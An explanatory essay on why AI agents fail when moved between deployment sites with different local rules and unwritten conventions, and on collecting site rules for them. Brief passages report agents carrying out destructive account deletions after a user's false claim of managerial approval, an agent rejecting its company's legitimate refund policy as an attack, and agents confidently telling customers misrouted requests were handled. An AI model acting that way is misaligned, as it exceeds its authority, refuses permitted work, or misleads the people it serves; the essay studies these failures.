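# Setting AI agents' permissions when rules and conventions differ from site to site

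## What an agent does not know when it arrives at a new site

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools. Besides returning text like a chatbot, it can run code, change a customer's record or send a message on someone's behalf. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, uses much the same definition. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent activity in that study, with smaller shares in customer service, sales, finance and other fields.

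Agents work in a loop. A program gives the model standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the request at hand. The model produces a tool call, which is a line in a fixed format that names one tool and the values to pass to it, such as a customer number for a look-up. The program executes the call, subject to the permissions that the user has granted (*Inference after coding agents*, 2026), and returns the result to the model. The model then chooses the next call, and the loop continues until the job is finished or the model stops to ask a person something. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, excludes fixed scripts from its definition of an agent because they do not change course when the observations change.

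An agent's knowledge of a workplace comes from the model's training, the text it is given, or the results of its tool calls. Training covers a good deal about how refunds or purchase orders usually work. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) points out that, in software development, training does not supply a particular company's naming conventions, deployment constraints or compliance requirements. *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (Kirchdorfer, Rebmann et al., 2026) makes the same point about business processes and adds that this knowledge varies between departments and teams as well as between companies.

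### A refund agent at three subsidiaries

In an invented example that later sections also use, a company installs the same refund agent at its three subsidiaries, Alder, Birch and Cedar. The agent reads customers' messages, looks up orders, issues refunds and writes replies.

- At Alder the agent may issue refunds of up to 500 dollars. Larger ones go to a supervisor.
- At Birch the agent must first offer the customer credit, and may refund the money only if the customer declines.
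- At Cedar the staff have a habit that appears in no document. Before they refuse a large customer, they telephone.

Suppose the agent has learned its job at Alder. When a customer of Birch asks for a 400 dollar refund, the agent pays at once, which would have been correct at Alder but breaks the rule at Birch. When a customer of Cedar asks for a refund after the deadline, the agent sends a polite refusal by email, as the written policy prescribes. But this customer is the company's largest account and expected to hear the decision from a person. An agent that is skilled at handling refunds could still make both mistakes.

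Tests of real models have included rules of this kind. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Stettler, Girardet and colleagues, 2026) gave support agents a $500 refund ceiling in some scenarios. In others, a refund was valid only after the customer had declined an extension and then a service credit.

Each subsidiary in the example is a *site*, a place of deployment with its own systems, rules and habits. A code repository, a hospital or a city can also be a site. Alder's ceiling and Birch's credit offer are *local rules*, requirements that hold at one site but may not hold at another. Cedar's telephone call is a *convention*, a habit that people at a site follow and expect, often without writing it down. An *exception* is a case where the usual rule does not apply, gives no answer, or would be wrong to follow to the letter. A request at Alder for 480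 dollars on an order paid for with a stolen card is an exception, because the agent should not pay it even though the amount is under the ceiling.

A *permission* is what the agent may do at a site without asking a person, and its *scope* is the limits on which actions it covers, on what, for whom, up to what amount and until when. Permission differs from ability. The payment software at Birch might accept a refund that the agent is not permitted to issue. Preventing this requires *enforcement*, a check outside the agent that allows or blocks the action regardless of what the agent intends. A *referral* is when the agent passes a case to a person for a decision. *Oversight demand* is the time people spend answering referrals, approving actions, checking results and correcting errors.

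### Four ways in which sites differ

Sites differ first in their interface and data. One subsidiary might keep its order history in a single table, while another spreads it across two systems and a shared drive. An agent typically fails here because it never finds the fact it needs or mistakes the wrong record for the right one. *WorkWorlds* (Hua and Lian, 2026) measured something close to this in a pharmaceutical company rebuilt from donated records. Three models were given eight tasks, sometimes with a few files chosen by an expert (a median of nine) and sometimes with everything the employee in that job could see, which for several jobs meant 775 files. The agents met 68.0% of the grading criteria with the full files and 76.7% with the hand-picked ones. When they found the evidence, they passed about equally often in both settings (84.2% and 82.7%), so the gap came from failing to find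 it. The sample is small, and the experiment varied the files available within one company rather than comparing two sites.

Written rules also differ from site to site, and an agent can complete its task while breaking one it could have read. The contributor's guide for Jinja, a Python library that fills in text templates, requires a change log entry with every code change. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that extended a Jinja function, added tests, updated the documentation and passed all 171 functional checks, but did not update the change log, which the task description had not mentioned. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) lists breaches of a project's contribution guidelines and AI policy among the reasons maintainers gave for rejecting AI-made changes.

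Kirchdorfer and colleagues wrote eleven purchasing rules for a made-up company and tested two models on ten requests. Without access to the rules, both models reached the outcome that company policy required in 30% of runs. With the relevant rules in front of them, they reached it in 88% and 95%. The 30% depends mostly on which requests were chosen, because a model that has never seen a rule complies with it only when the ordinary thing to do happens to be what the company wants.

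Failures caused by unwritten conventions are harder to spot, because the agent completes the task and contradicts no document, yet people at the site still object. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the agent to a new employee on their first day at a care home, who has to work out from other people's reactions where to walk and who may change the television channel. Its test puts a newcomer into a simple simulated café, shop or post office where everyone is subject to one arbitrary, unstated rule. Anyone who breaks the rule gets a visible red mark. The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the rule and then has to run errands without breaking it.

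Claude Opus 5 achieved 95.7% of its goals but finished the whole errand without a violation in only 55.3% of test episodes. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 44.0%, and in 90.7% once the experimenters told it the rule, so most of its shortfall came from not knowing the convention rather than from being unable to follow it. Conventions may be harder to learn in real workplaces, where disapproval can come late or in private, and *Reading the Room* (2026) observes that sanctions often don't show which rule someone broke. However, the test's rules were arbitrary by design, whereas a newcomer to Cedar might well guess that large customers like a telephone call.

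The staff at Cedar can sometimes write the habit down, but not always completely. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) distinguishes explicit norms, which people can state as rules, from implicit ones, on which members of a culture agree case by case without being able to state the rule. If the staff at Cedar agree about which customers count as large but cannot say how they tell, a document will capture only part of the convention.

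Finally, sites with identical software, rules and habits can still differ in how often unusual cases occur. Organisations tend to record what to do but not when not to do it. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) gives the example of a policy that tells staff to empathise with an upset customer before discussing a solution. The policy does not mention the customer who only wanted to know the refund amount and got angrier when staff kept sympathising. An agent that meets such a customer follows the policy even though it does not fit.

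How often an agent fails at a site depends on the mix of cases there. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent fails on 1% of ordinary requests and 20% of unusual ones at every site. At a site where 2% of requests are unusual, it fails 1.38% of the time. At a second site, where 30% are unusual, it fails 6.7% of the time, nearly five times as often, even though the agent and the rules are the same. Having the agent refer every unusual case to a person doesn't remove the difference, because staff at the first site would then receive 20 referrals per thousand requests and staff at the second would receive 300.

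### The thesis and the average

The thesis under test is that differences between sites cause agents to fail and also increase the demand for oversight. Either effect can occur without the other. An agent that refers every doubtful case may make hardly any errors but take up half of somebody's day. An agent at Cedar may offend large customers for months without taking up any supervisor's time, because nobody has connected the lost accounts with the emails.

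Useful evidence for the first part of the thesis comes from studies that either change the site while holding the agent and the task fixed, or supply the missing local knowledge and check whether the failures go away. Studies of *transfer*, meaning how far skill learned in one environment carries over to another, use the first design. Testing the second part requires counting human time, and direct counts are scarce, so the closest evidence is indirect. Anthropic classified 500,000 human interruptions of its coding agent, and in 32% of them the person was supplying missing technical context or corrections. When the agent stopped on its own, it was asking for missing credentials or access in 12% of cases and for approval in 11%. Some of that is surely local knowledge, but it is impossible to say how much, because the 32% combines explanations of project conventions with corrections of plain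 mistakes, and the classifier was itself a Claude model. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026), an industry study, lists fragmented organisational knowledge among the barriers that keep agents out of regular production work, which is also consistent with the thesis but doesn't quantify the effect.

An operator who looks only at the overall failure rate can miss a site where the agent fails often. Suppose an agent handles a thousand tasks at each of ten sites, failing 1% of the time at nine of them and 20% of the time at the tenth. It fails 90 times at the nine good sites together and 200 times at the bad one, so the overall failure rate is 2.9%. The rate would be the same if the agent failed 2.9% of the time at every site, but the two cases call for different responses. In the uneven case, 69% of failures come from one site, and an operator who spreads human checks evenly spends nine-tenths of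 the reviewers' time on sites that produce less than a third of the failures. The bad site can be even harder to notice when traffic is unequal. If it handles one task in a hundred and the agent fails 1% of the time everywhere else, the overall rate is about 1.2%.

Published scores show the same pattern. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, two models tie at 64.32% overall. One of them, GPT-4.1 Nano, passes 81% of the retail tasks but only 32% of the customer support tasks. The other is also weak, but more evenly across tasks. These results compare kinds of work rather than sites, but an average can hide differences between sites in the same way.

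### Rival explanations

Breaking the figure down by site shows the operator where the failures are, but not what causes them. At least three explanations other than the thesis could account for them.

The work at the tenth site may just be harder. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes technical from organizational difficulty. Technical difficulty is what remains once the goal, the inputs and the authority to act are given. Organizational difficulty arises when the person or agent has to find those things, reconcile them or obtain them from others. In the paper's example, a human resources employee must determine service dates after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the answer depends on a handbook, a merger agreement, a consultant and several people who may disagree. A single score does not show which kind of difficulty caused a failure.

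Some organizational difficulty comes from differences between sites, but a job can also be organizationally hard in the same way everywhere. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) placed agents in simulated companies for a working day, and on average they passed 92.8% of the technical checks and 69.7% of the organizational ones. In one task the strongest agent, acting as a television programming director, offered an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had agreed. The advertiser's contract, which was among the agent's own files, required that agreement, so the mistake could reflect either a general lack of tact about other people's decisions or ignorance of a local rule. Professionals in the same role, at a company new to them and with the clock running at eight times normal speed, met only 39.6% of the checks when they worked without an AI assistant.

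A weak model is another possible reason for an agent's failure at a site. In the test by Li and colleagues, Llama-3.2-11B achieved 3% of its goals, so its failure to learn the hidden rule is very little evidence about hidden rules. If one site runs an older or cheaper model than the others, the model may account for all the differences that seem to come from the site.

Someone may also attack an agent by deliberately feeding it false claims or instructions. In tests on a simulated system, Stettler and colleagues, who work for an access-control vendor, had a user tell a support agent that a manager had verbally approved deleting some accounts. When the agents had access to every tool, they carried out a destructive action in 23 of 60 runs. A site that attracts more such users will look like a site with difficult local rules. An agent can also mistake a site's real policy for an attack. In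 3 of 10 runs of an ordinary refund request, Claude Opus 4.7 looked up the customer, checked what the customer was entitled to, and escalated the case as the $500 limit required, but then rejected the company's own policy as an attack in its reply.

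## Predicting how well an agent will carry over to a new environment

An operator whose agent does well at Alder would like to know how it will do at Cedar before switching it on there. The success rates of agents already working at Cedar don't predict this well, since Cedar may get harder requests or run a weaker model. In a crossed design, every model attempts every task at every site, so a difference between sites cannot come from a different mix of tasks or models.

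### Splitting success into parts

In a crossed design, the success of model m on task t at site s is a sum:

y(m, t, s) = μ + M(m) + T(t) + S(s) + MS(m, s) + e(m, t, s)

Here μ is the average of all the results. M(m) is model m's average minus μ, so a model that beats the overall average by five points has M = +5. T(t) and S(s) are the same differences for task t and site s. MS(m, s), the model-by-site part, is how much better or worse model m does at site s than expected from its own average and the site's average. The remainder, e, includes chance and any effects specific to one task at one site.

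The table gives invented success rates, in percent, for two models and two kinds of refund request.

| Model and task | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, routine refund | 95 | 85 | 60 |
| Model A, disputed refund | 85 | 75 | 50 |
| Model B, routine refund | 75 | 65 | 70 |
| Model B, disputed refund | 65 | 55 | 60 |

The overall average is 70%. Model A averages 75% and model B 65%, while the three sites average 80%, 70% and 60%. From these figures, we would expect model A to succeed 65% of the time at Cedar (70, plus 5 for the model, minus 10 for the site). It averages 55% there, so its model-by-site part at Cedar is -10. Model B beats model A at Cedar by ten points, despite its lower overall average.

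Squaring each part and adding up the squares over the twelve cells lets us compare the sizes of the parts. Of a total of 2,000, the models account for 300 (15%), the tasks for 300 (15%), the sites for 800 (40%) and the model-by-site part for 600 (30%). The invented figures leave no remainder, but real ones would.

When the model-by-site part is small, an operator can estimate how a new model will do at Cedar from its results elsewhere and other models' results at Cedar. Here the part is so large that the only reliable way to find out is to run the model at Cedar.

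Small pilots exaggerate the model-by-site part, because it includes chance differences between the measured success rates. If each model makes fifty attempts at each site and succeeds 70% of the time, each measured rate has a standard error of about 6.5 points. The change in model A's lead over model B between two sites is calculated from four such rates, so its standard error is about 13 points. A ten-point change in the lead could easily be due to chance.

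The harness, the program that runs the agent's loop and supplies its tools, also has to stay the same. On the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in OpenAI's Codex CLI and 78.2% in the benchmark's own harness, Terminus 2. If Alder used one harness and Birch the other, a gap of about five points caused by the harness could be mistaken for a difference between the sites.

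Because of local rules, the right answer to the same refund request differs between Alder and Birch. A crossed test of local rules therefore has to keep the customer's request the same and score the agent against each site's requirements. The experiments below avoid this difficulty by changing the environment or its interface and leaving out local rules.

### The same errand in an unfamiliar app

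Tran, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Tasks, Different Apps*, came close to a fully crossed design on Android phones. They wrote or borrowed 100 tasks in ten categories, such as calendars, messages and clocks, and paired each task with several apps that do the same job, using 52 apps in all. Each task kept the same goal, starting state and test of success in every app. A request to set an alarm for 6:00 PM, for example, succeeds in any clock app if an enabled alarm for that time exists at the end. They kept a pairing only if a person could complete the task in that app using the same six basic actions as the agent.

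Eleven of the apps came from AndroidWorld, an established test that developers had used to tune several of the agents, and the other 41 were new. The eleven agents that worked from the instruction alone succeeded on 38.7% of tasks in the original apps and 27.3% in the new ones. On the tasks inherited from AndroidWorld, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 81.1% to 52.1% and GPT-5.1 from 60.4% to 41.8%.

The agents that scored highest in the original apps lost the most points in the new ones, partly because they started with higher scores. Even so, the same four systems, all built on Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.1, scored highest in both sets of apps. Scores in familiar software were therefore a fair guide to which agents would do better on average in new software, but a poor guide to how often they would succeed. They were even less reliable for predicting success in a particular app, because an agent's success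 rate typically varied across the new apps with a standard deviation of 20 to 37 points.

The new apps may be harder to operate, so even an agent that had seen none of the 52 would show a gap. One agent's results suggest that familiarity also matters. UI Voyager-4B, a small model trained to operate screens, fell from 53.9% to 28.6% on the tasks inherited from AndroidWorld, but only from 23.2% to 19.1% on newly written tasks in the same apps. Harder apps should have lowered its scores on both sets. But other agents show different patterns, and on average the two sets of tasks produced almost the same drop (13.3 and 13.8 points).

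Giving the agents a plan didn't close the gap. Tran and colleagues had Gemini write a short plan for each task without seeing the app, and gave the plans to five of the agents. Success rose by 3.2 points in five categories and fell by 3.5 points in the other five. A plan could list the steps for adding a contact, but not where to find the save button in an unfamiliar app.

### Training in one environment and testing in others

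*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines how training ties an agent to one environment. The researchers trained two small Qwen2.5 models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters (3B and 7B), using reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts each task several times, the environment scores the attempts, and training makes the moves in the better attempts more likely.

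There were five text environments. WebShop is a simulated online shop, SearchQA has the agent answer questions with a search engine, and TextCraft is a crafting game. In AlfWorld the agent does chores in a simulated household, and in BabyAI it moves around a grid finding and handling objects. Each model trained in one environment and then took the tests of all five. These are the 7B model's scores:

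| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | AlfWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| AlfWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

Training on AlfWorld raised the AlfWorld score by 65.4 points and the other scores by 3.1 points on average. Training on BabyAI raised the BabyAI score by 21.8 points and lowered the others by 3.2. Across all five training environments, the 7B model gained 41.5 points in the environment it trained on and 3.4 in the others, while the 3B model gained 50.7 and 3.3.

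The average change in environments where a model had not trained was small, but individual scores changed a lot in both directions. Of the 7B model's twenty scores in these environments, fifteen rose and five fell, ranging from a loss of 18.3 points on WebShop after training on BabyAI to a gain of 18.5 on WebShop after training on SearchQA. Xi and colleagues attribute that gain to a shared skill. The untrained model pasted the customer's whole request into the shop's search bar, while the model trained on SearchQA had learned to search for the key details. They think AlfWorld was hard to transfer to because it responds to every invalid action with "Nothing happens", so the agent learns nothing from its mistakes.

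The formula attributes about 45% of the variation in this table to the environment, 7% to the model version and 47% to the model-by-environment component. Most of that 47% comes from the five cells in which a model was tested in the environment it was trained in. Because the tasks differ between environments, the 45% includes differences in task difficulty as well as the effect of the environment itself. A fully crossed design would have separated the two.

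New tasks in a familiar environment were much less of an obstacle. After training on only the easier WebShop tasks, the 7B model's score on the harder ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. Models also made different kinds of errors in unfamiliar environments. On WebShop, GPT-5-mini classified 21.9% of the errors of models trained elsewhere as forgetting or contradicting earlier steps, compared with 4.3% for models trained on WebShop.

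#### Why BabyAI training did harm

BabyAI gives the agent a list of valid actions at every step, and none of the other environments does. Xi and colleagues argue that the model comes to depend on the list, gets worse at reasoning far ahead, and fails to produce valid actions where there is no list. This would explain the fall on WebShop from 28.6 to 10.3, but it fits the rest of their results badly. The 7B model trained on BabyAI got slightly better at TextCraft and AlfWorld, which have no list either, and the 3B model trained on BabyAI nearly doubled its WebShop score, from 15.3 to 28.4.

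A student project tested the explanation by training the 3B model on BabyAI with the list and without it. Both versions improved by about five points on BabyAI, and both still beat the untrained model when tested without the list. Neither did better or worse on AlfWorld than before training. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because the students trained each version only once and the untrained model already failed almost 99% of AlfWorld tasks, which left little room for its score to fall. They also didn't test the 7B model or WebShop, where the harm had appeared.

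#### Training in several environments

Xi and colleagues also trained the 7B model on one environment and then another, covering all twenty ordered pairs of the five environments. Training on the second usually lowered the score on the first only a little. A model trained on WebShop and then TextCraft still scored 86.3 on WebShop, and its 82.5 on TextCraft was slightly higher than the 80.9 reached by training on TextCraft alone. Training on all five environments in succession worked about as well as mixing them from the start, although scores on AlfWorld and SearchQA sometimes fell along the way.

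Their results support the claim that training in several environments makes the model good in all of them, which is narrower than their conclusion that such training substantially improves generalization. Models trained in two environments gained an average of 3.8 points over the untrained model in the three environments left out, compared with 3.4 for models trained in one. Excluding every model trained on BabyAI raises these averages to 6.1 and 5.1, so BabyAI doesn't explain the small difference. The mixed training covered all five environments, which left no unfamiliar one to test.

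On this evidence, a company with three subsidiaries would do better to train an agent on all three than to train it on two and expect it to work in the third. Five environments are too few to show whether training on thirty or three hundred would produce an agent that can cope with a new one.

### Which kinds of training do less damage elsewhere

A company can't train an agent on a site it hasn't opened yet, so it would help to know which training environments best preserve an agent's skill elsewhere. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on WebShop, AlfWorld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and a simulated laboratory called SciWorld. The original model almost always failed on WebShop and SciWorld, so they first prepared two starting versions. One was briefly trained with reinforcement learning on WebShop. The other was also trained to imitate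 recorded examples from WebShop, AlfWorld and SciWorld.

From the second starting version, training in any one environment lowered the scores in all three others, but Xi and colleagues had found mostly small gains. For example, training on AlfWorld raised the WebShop score of Xi's 7B model from 28.6 to 34.3, but lowered that of this version of Llama from 38.3 to 30.5. The Llama model had already been trained on WebShop and so had earlier gains to lose, which may fully explain the difference. Either way, it isn't safe to apply a transfer figure measured on one model to another.

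Liu and colleagues found that the losses were smaller when the training environment gave the agent a lot to read at each step and its tasks took many steps. SciWorld and Sokoban, which did best, averaged around 3,000 characters per step and 44 steps per task. WebShop had as much text but shorter tasks, at 34 steps. AlfWorld came last, with long tasks but only about half the text. Realism didn't seem to matter, since training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, preserved more skill than training on AlfWorld, a simulated household. With only four environments and two properties, though, a pattern could easily appear by chance, and Liu and colleagues call this part of their evidence indicative rather than conclusive.

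They then deliberately changed one of the properties by adding irrelevant text to what the agent saw in about half of the training runs. For example, a monitor in the simulated house showed a random shopping page. Of fifteen scores in other environments, eleven rose, three fell and one stayed the same. The largest gains were sizeable. After training on WebShop, for instance, the second version's AlfWorld score was 25.8% with the added text and 17.0% without it. But fourteen of the fifteen scores were still below the starting model's, so the added text reduced the losses without producing much positive transfer.

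Letting the model write out its reasoning before each action made a larger difference in some cases. The model trained on AlfWorld succeeded on 30.5% of WebShop tasks with written reasoning and 1.0% without it, while its AlfWorld score was only about nine points lower without it. An operator who tested that model on AlfWorld alone would have had little warning of the drop on WebShop.

As in Xi's experiments, the recorded examples helped preserve performance only in the environments they came from. Training on Sokoban cut the first version's WebShop score from 34.4% to 15.0%, but the second version's only from 38.3% to 34.0%. The examples did not cover Sokoban, and training on WebShop lowered the second version's Sokoban score from 14.1% to 9.0%, while the first version's barely changed.

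#### Learning what an action does or learning its name

*What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined what agents learn by imitating recorded runs of a stronger model. The researchers changed only the names of the actions in the test environments. "Click" might become "press" or a meaningless symbol, but the instructions still described what each action did. An agent that had learned what clicking is for should therefore be able to use the action under its new name.

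AgentLM-14b, an older model tuned on such recordings, scored 61.2 on WebShop with the original names, 4.4 with synonyms and 3.1 with symbols. In one run, a tuned agent tried to click, and the environment returned an error with the instruction to use "press" instead. The agent then tried to click again.

Newer models held up better, but not in every environment. Tuning raised Qwen3-14b's score on WebShop from 9.6 to 88.9, and the tuned model still scored 84.0 when synonyms replaced the original names and 81.8 when symbols did. On SciWorld, the same tuning raised the score by 26.6 points with the original names, 14.3 with synonyms and only 4.2 with symbols. On AlfWorld with symbols, tuning lowered the score from 45 to 36.

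Gu and colleagues suggest that agents memorise names when an environment has many different actions and the recordings contain few examples of each. They recommend more examples per tool, or introducing the tools in stages. Renaming can also lower the score of a model not tuned on these recordings. GPT-5-mini's score fell from 36.2 to 1.3 on one version of WebShop when symbols replaced the names. A tuned model's drop is therefore proof of memorising only if the untuned model's score stays about the same.

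Before moving a tuned agent to another site, an operator can repeat the check with little effort by renaming the tools in a test copy of the software and seeing whether the agent's score drops. An agent that still tries to use "click" after being told the tool is now called "press" is a poor candidate for a site with a different refund procedure.

### From unfamiliar interfaces to unfamiliar rules

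The training experiments used mostly small models and simple simulated worlds, so they are most relevant to a company that tunes a small open model on its own records at Alder and then installs it at Birch. They are weaker evidence about large general-purpose models, which are trained on far more varied material. The phone experiment is better evidence about those models because it tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.1, which lost between 19 and 29 points. Stronger models released since then may lose less.

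For *Running the Gauntlet* (June 2026), Vysotskyi, Lin and colleagues built 100 tasks in five professional web applications that other tests rarely cover, including a video editor and a circuit designer. The best agent completed 19.1% of the tasks, while people without expertise completed over 80%. But the tasks also require skills such as 3D reasoning and following events over time, so the agents may have failed because they lacked those skills rather than because the software was unfamiliar. Separating these explanations would require testing agents on the same tasks in familiar software.

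Most of these tests also measure how an agent performs when it first encounters an environment, carrying nothing over from one task to the next. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* instead measures whether a model's score improves when it plays an obscure board game repeatedly and takes notes. An agent that starts ten points behind at Cedar but learns from its first hundred cases could be a better choice than one that starts level and never improves.

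None of these experiments isolated a change of local rule, which is a more serious limitation for someone setting permissions. When only the interface changes, the agent often finds out quickly that something is wrong because the button isn't there or the software rejects the command. But when a rule changes, the familiar action still works. Birch's payment software accepts the refund, and nothing on the screen shows that the agent should have offered credit first.

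The interface results could therefore make unfamiliar rules look either easier or harder to handle than they are. A more capable model should get better at navigating an unfamiliar screen, because the information it needs is on the screen. But it still can't learn Birch's credit rule if the rule appears nowhere it can look, so that problem may persist after the interface gap has closed. A missing rule can, however, be easier to fix than trouble with an interface. In Kirchdorfer and colleagues' purchasing test, supplying the rules removed most of the failures, whereas a written plan barely helped agents in an unfamiliar app.

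An operator can measure the two problems separately by running the crossed test twice, once with the agent's ordinary instructions and once with each site's written rules added. Suppose that adding the rules raises model A's score at Cedar from 55% to 75%, while its score at Alder stays at 90%. Missing written rules then account for 20 of the 35 points between the two sites. The other 15 come from something that adding the rules did not fix, such as the software, the data or an unwritten habit.

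## Collecting a site's rules and getting the agent to apply them

Before an operator can add Cedar's rules to the agent's instructions, somebody has to collect them. That takes five steps: finding the sources, deciding which version of each rule is in force, recording what the sources leave open, putting the rules in a form the agent can use, and updating them when they change. A mistake at any step can lead the agent to break a rule, but the agent can also fail to apply a correctly collected rule. Either way, the operator sees only the result, such as a Birch customer getting a refund without an offer of credit.

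### A test of the whole process

*Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) tests the five steps together. A coding agent, called the builder, reads a company's documents and team chats, a description of its ticketing software and a few example tickets, then writes a customer support agent. The support agent cannot open the company's documents, so it has only what the builder stored in it. It handles each ticket by messaging a customer, played by a language model, and acting in a simulated ticketing system. In two of the three settings, the company then changes its policies in five rounds, and the builder has to update the agent after each.

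| Setting | Documents and chats | Tickets | Runs | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Inference, a seller of AI computing | 26, rising to 79 | 290 | 7 | 2,030 |
| Skyway Air, an airline | 10,398, rising to 10,684 | 311 | 36 | 11,196 |
| Knowledge Perturbations, five versions of Redwood's first documents | 22 to 60 in each | 67 | 7 | 2,345 |
| Total | | 668 | 50 | 15,571 |

At Redwood, seven models served as builders and could choose any design. At Skyway, six of those models each built the same six prescribed designs. Every support agent ran on the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so that the results would reflect what the builders had made.

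A program grades each ticket by checking the final state of the ticketing system, for example whether the right team has the ticket and whether the agent made a forbidden payment. The ticket passes only if every check passes. Possible causes of each failed check are then considered in a fixed order. First, if the software or a provider broke down, the experimenters rerun the ticket. Next, if the support agent does not start, exceeds its limit on prompt length or lacks a rule that governs the check, the builder is at fault. Otherwise, the support agent is at fault, because it never obtained a decisive fact from the customer, crashed, or had everything it needed and still did the wrong thing. A language model judges whether each rule is present and must quote it word for word. A program discards any quote that does not appear in the agent's files.

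### Finding the sources

Rules are often in places that people don't usually think of as documentation. At Skyway, some were in team chats, but the DeepSeek builder dismissed the chat channels and every page outside the official playbooks as distractions.

Agents left to look up the rules themselves often don't. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) turned the contributor documentation of 12 open-source Python projects into 823 rules that a program can check. They gave four models 500 bugs to fix, along with the documentation's address and an instruction to read it first. The agents tried to open the documentation in 28.9% of runs and retrieved some of the rules' text in 12.6%. They broke 43.1% of the rules that applied to their work. Most of the fixes passed the projects' tests, so the tests did not reveal these violations.

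Some conventions exist only in old discussions. *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in Django, a framework for building websites, that made database searches return duplicate results. A contributor fixed it with a command called distinct(), and the fix passed every test. Developers later withdrew it because it failed on PostgreSQL, one of the databases Django's users run, and the bug stayed open for nearly ten years until reviewers compared three solutions and chose another. When the researchers gave the same bug to an agent running Gemini 3 Pro, it used distinct() and passed every test. The reason to avoid distinct() was in a code review. The researchers collected 1,787 such constraints for 495 bugs and feature requests in six projects. A language model judged whether agents' solutions met these constraints, and fewer than half of the solutions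 that passed the tests met them all.

Other conventions appear only in the code. RepoNorm, a tool built by He and colleagues, who reported the missing change log entry in Jinja, proposes conventions and then searches for counterexamples. In Jinja, several functions that reduce a list to one value return a special "undefined" value when the list is empty. The tool first proposed that all such functions do this. But the function that adds up a list returns zero, and the one that joins text returns empty text, so the tool narrowed the rule to functions that pick one element from the list. It leaves doubtful rules for a person to review. In a sample of the rules it delivered, 86% were correct, so an operator using such a tool still needs someone to check the list.

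Cedar's telephone call is a habit recorded in neither code nor documents. The most practical way to learn of such a habit is from the complaint that follows when the agent breaks it. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) recommends recording every expert's rejection of an agent's work as a rule, together with the reason, because a rule that stays in conversation cannot prevent the same mistake next time. If a supervisor has to give the agent the same correction twice, the collection is missing a rule.

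### Deciding which version is in force

The sources of a site's rules will disagree. Dawarich, an app that records where its user has been, has two instruction files for coding agents, because different agents read different files. One requires the agent to check its code's formatting with Prettier, and the other requires Biome. Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026) studied 3,387 instruction files in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* and compared 386 pairs of matching sections from different files in the same repository. In 16.1% of the pairs, an agent would behave differently depending on which file it read. Some of those differences may be deliberate, since half of all the pairs covered different parts of the repository. Common signs of a conflict are that two agents at one site do the same job in different ways, or that one agent keeps doing what was correct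 last year.

Devanathan and colleagues gave their builders a note-writing guide that covers such conflicts. The builder copies names and numbers exactly and records where each fact came from. When a source contradicts an existing note, the builder decides which is current and writes the decision into the note, so that the notes never contain two conflicting answers.

Adding archived pages and drafts that contradicted Redwood's rules did not lower the pass rate, because the pages carried dates or labels and the builders could read every one. Contradictory pages in real use often have neither, as Devanathan and colleagues acknowledge. At Skyway, where builders could not read everything closely, some agents accumulated outdated versions of rules. A few outdated versions did little harm. On one hotel refund ticket, agents holding three or four old versions of the rule passed all 14 attempts.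 But among tickets for which the agent had every rule it needed, the pass rate fell from about seven in ten to one in three once the agent also held six or more outdated versions. Part of that fall may be because rules that a company revises often are also harder to apply.

If two undated documents at Birch disagree about the credit offer, the builder has to ask whoever is responsible for the rule. That person can be hard to identify. Across the four file formats that Shanto and colleagues studied, an average of only 18.8% of files named an owner or contact.

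### Recording what the documents leave out

In the Knowledge Perturbations setting, the researchers tested the effect of missing rules by deleting decisive clauses from two of Redwood's rules and keeping the tickets the same. The median builder's pass rate fell by 15 points compared with the complete documents. Spreading the rules over several pages lowered the pass rate much less.

One of the deleted clauses named the team that handles requests to export audit logs, the records of who did what in a system. Without that clause, the agent should have left the team field alone or handed the ticket to a person. Agents from six of the seven builders failed all these tickets. They sent the requests to a team called Eng Platform, which appeared only in a note marked as no longer applicable, and told customers their requests were on the way.

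A mistake like this is hard to notice, because the ticket looks complete and the customer has a confident answer. The builder can reduce the risk by listing the decisions the agent will have to make and finding the rule that settles each one. If no rule exists, the notes should record that and include the name of someone who can decide. Without such an entry, the agent would find only an old hint on the subject. The benchmark did not test these entries, and they help only if the agent stops to ask when it finds one, which the next section covers.

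### Putting the rules in a usable form

The six designs at Skyway differ in what the agent stores and how it looks things up. In two, the agent keeps the original documents. In the other four, the builder rewrites them as linked notes, as a set of prompts and step-by-step workflows, or as a graph of facts and their connections. Some agents look things up with a search index, which returns the passages that best match a query. Others use shell commands to list files, search for a word and open a page.

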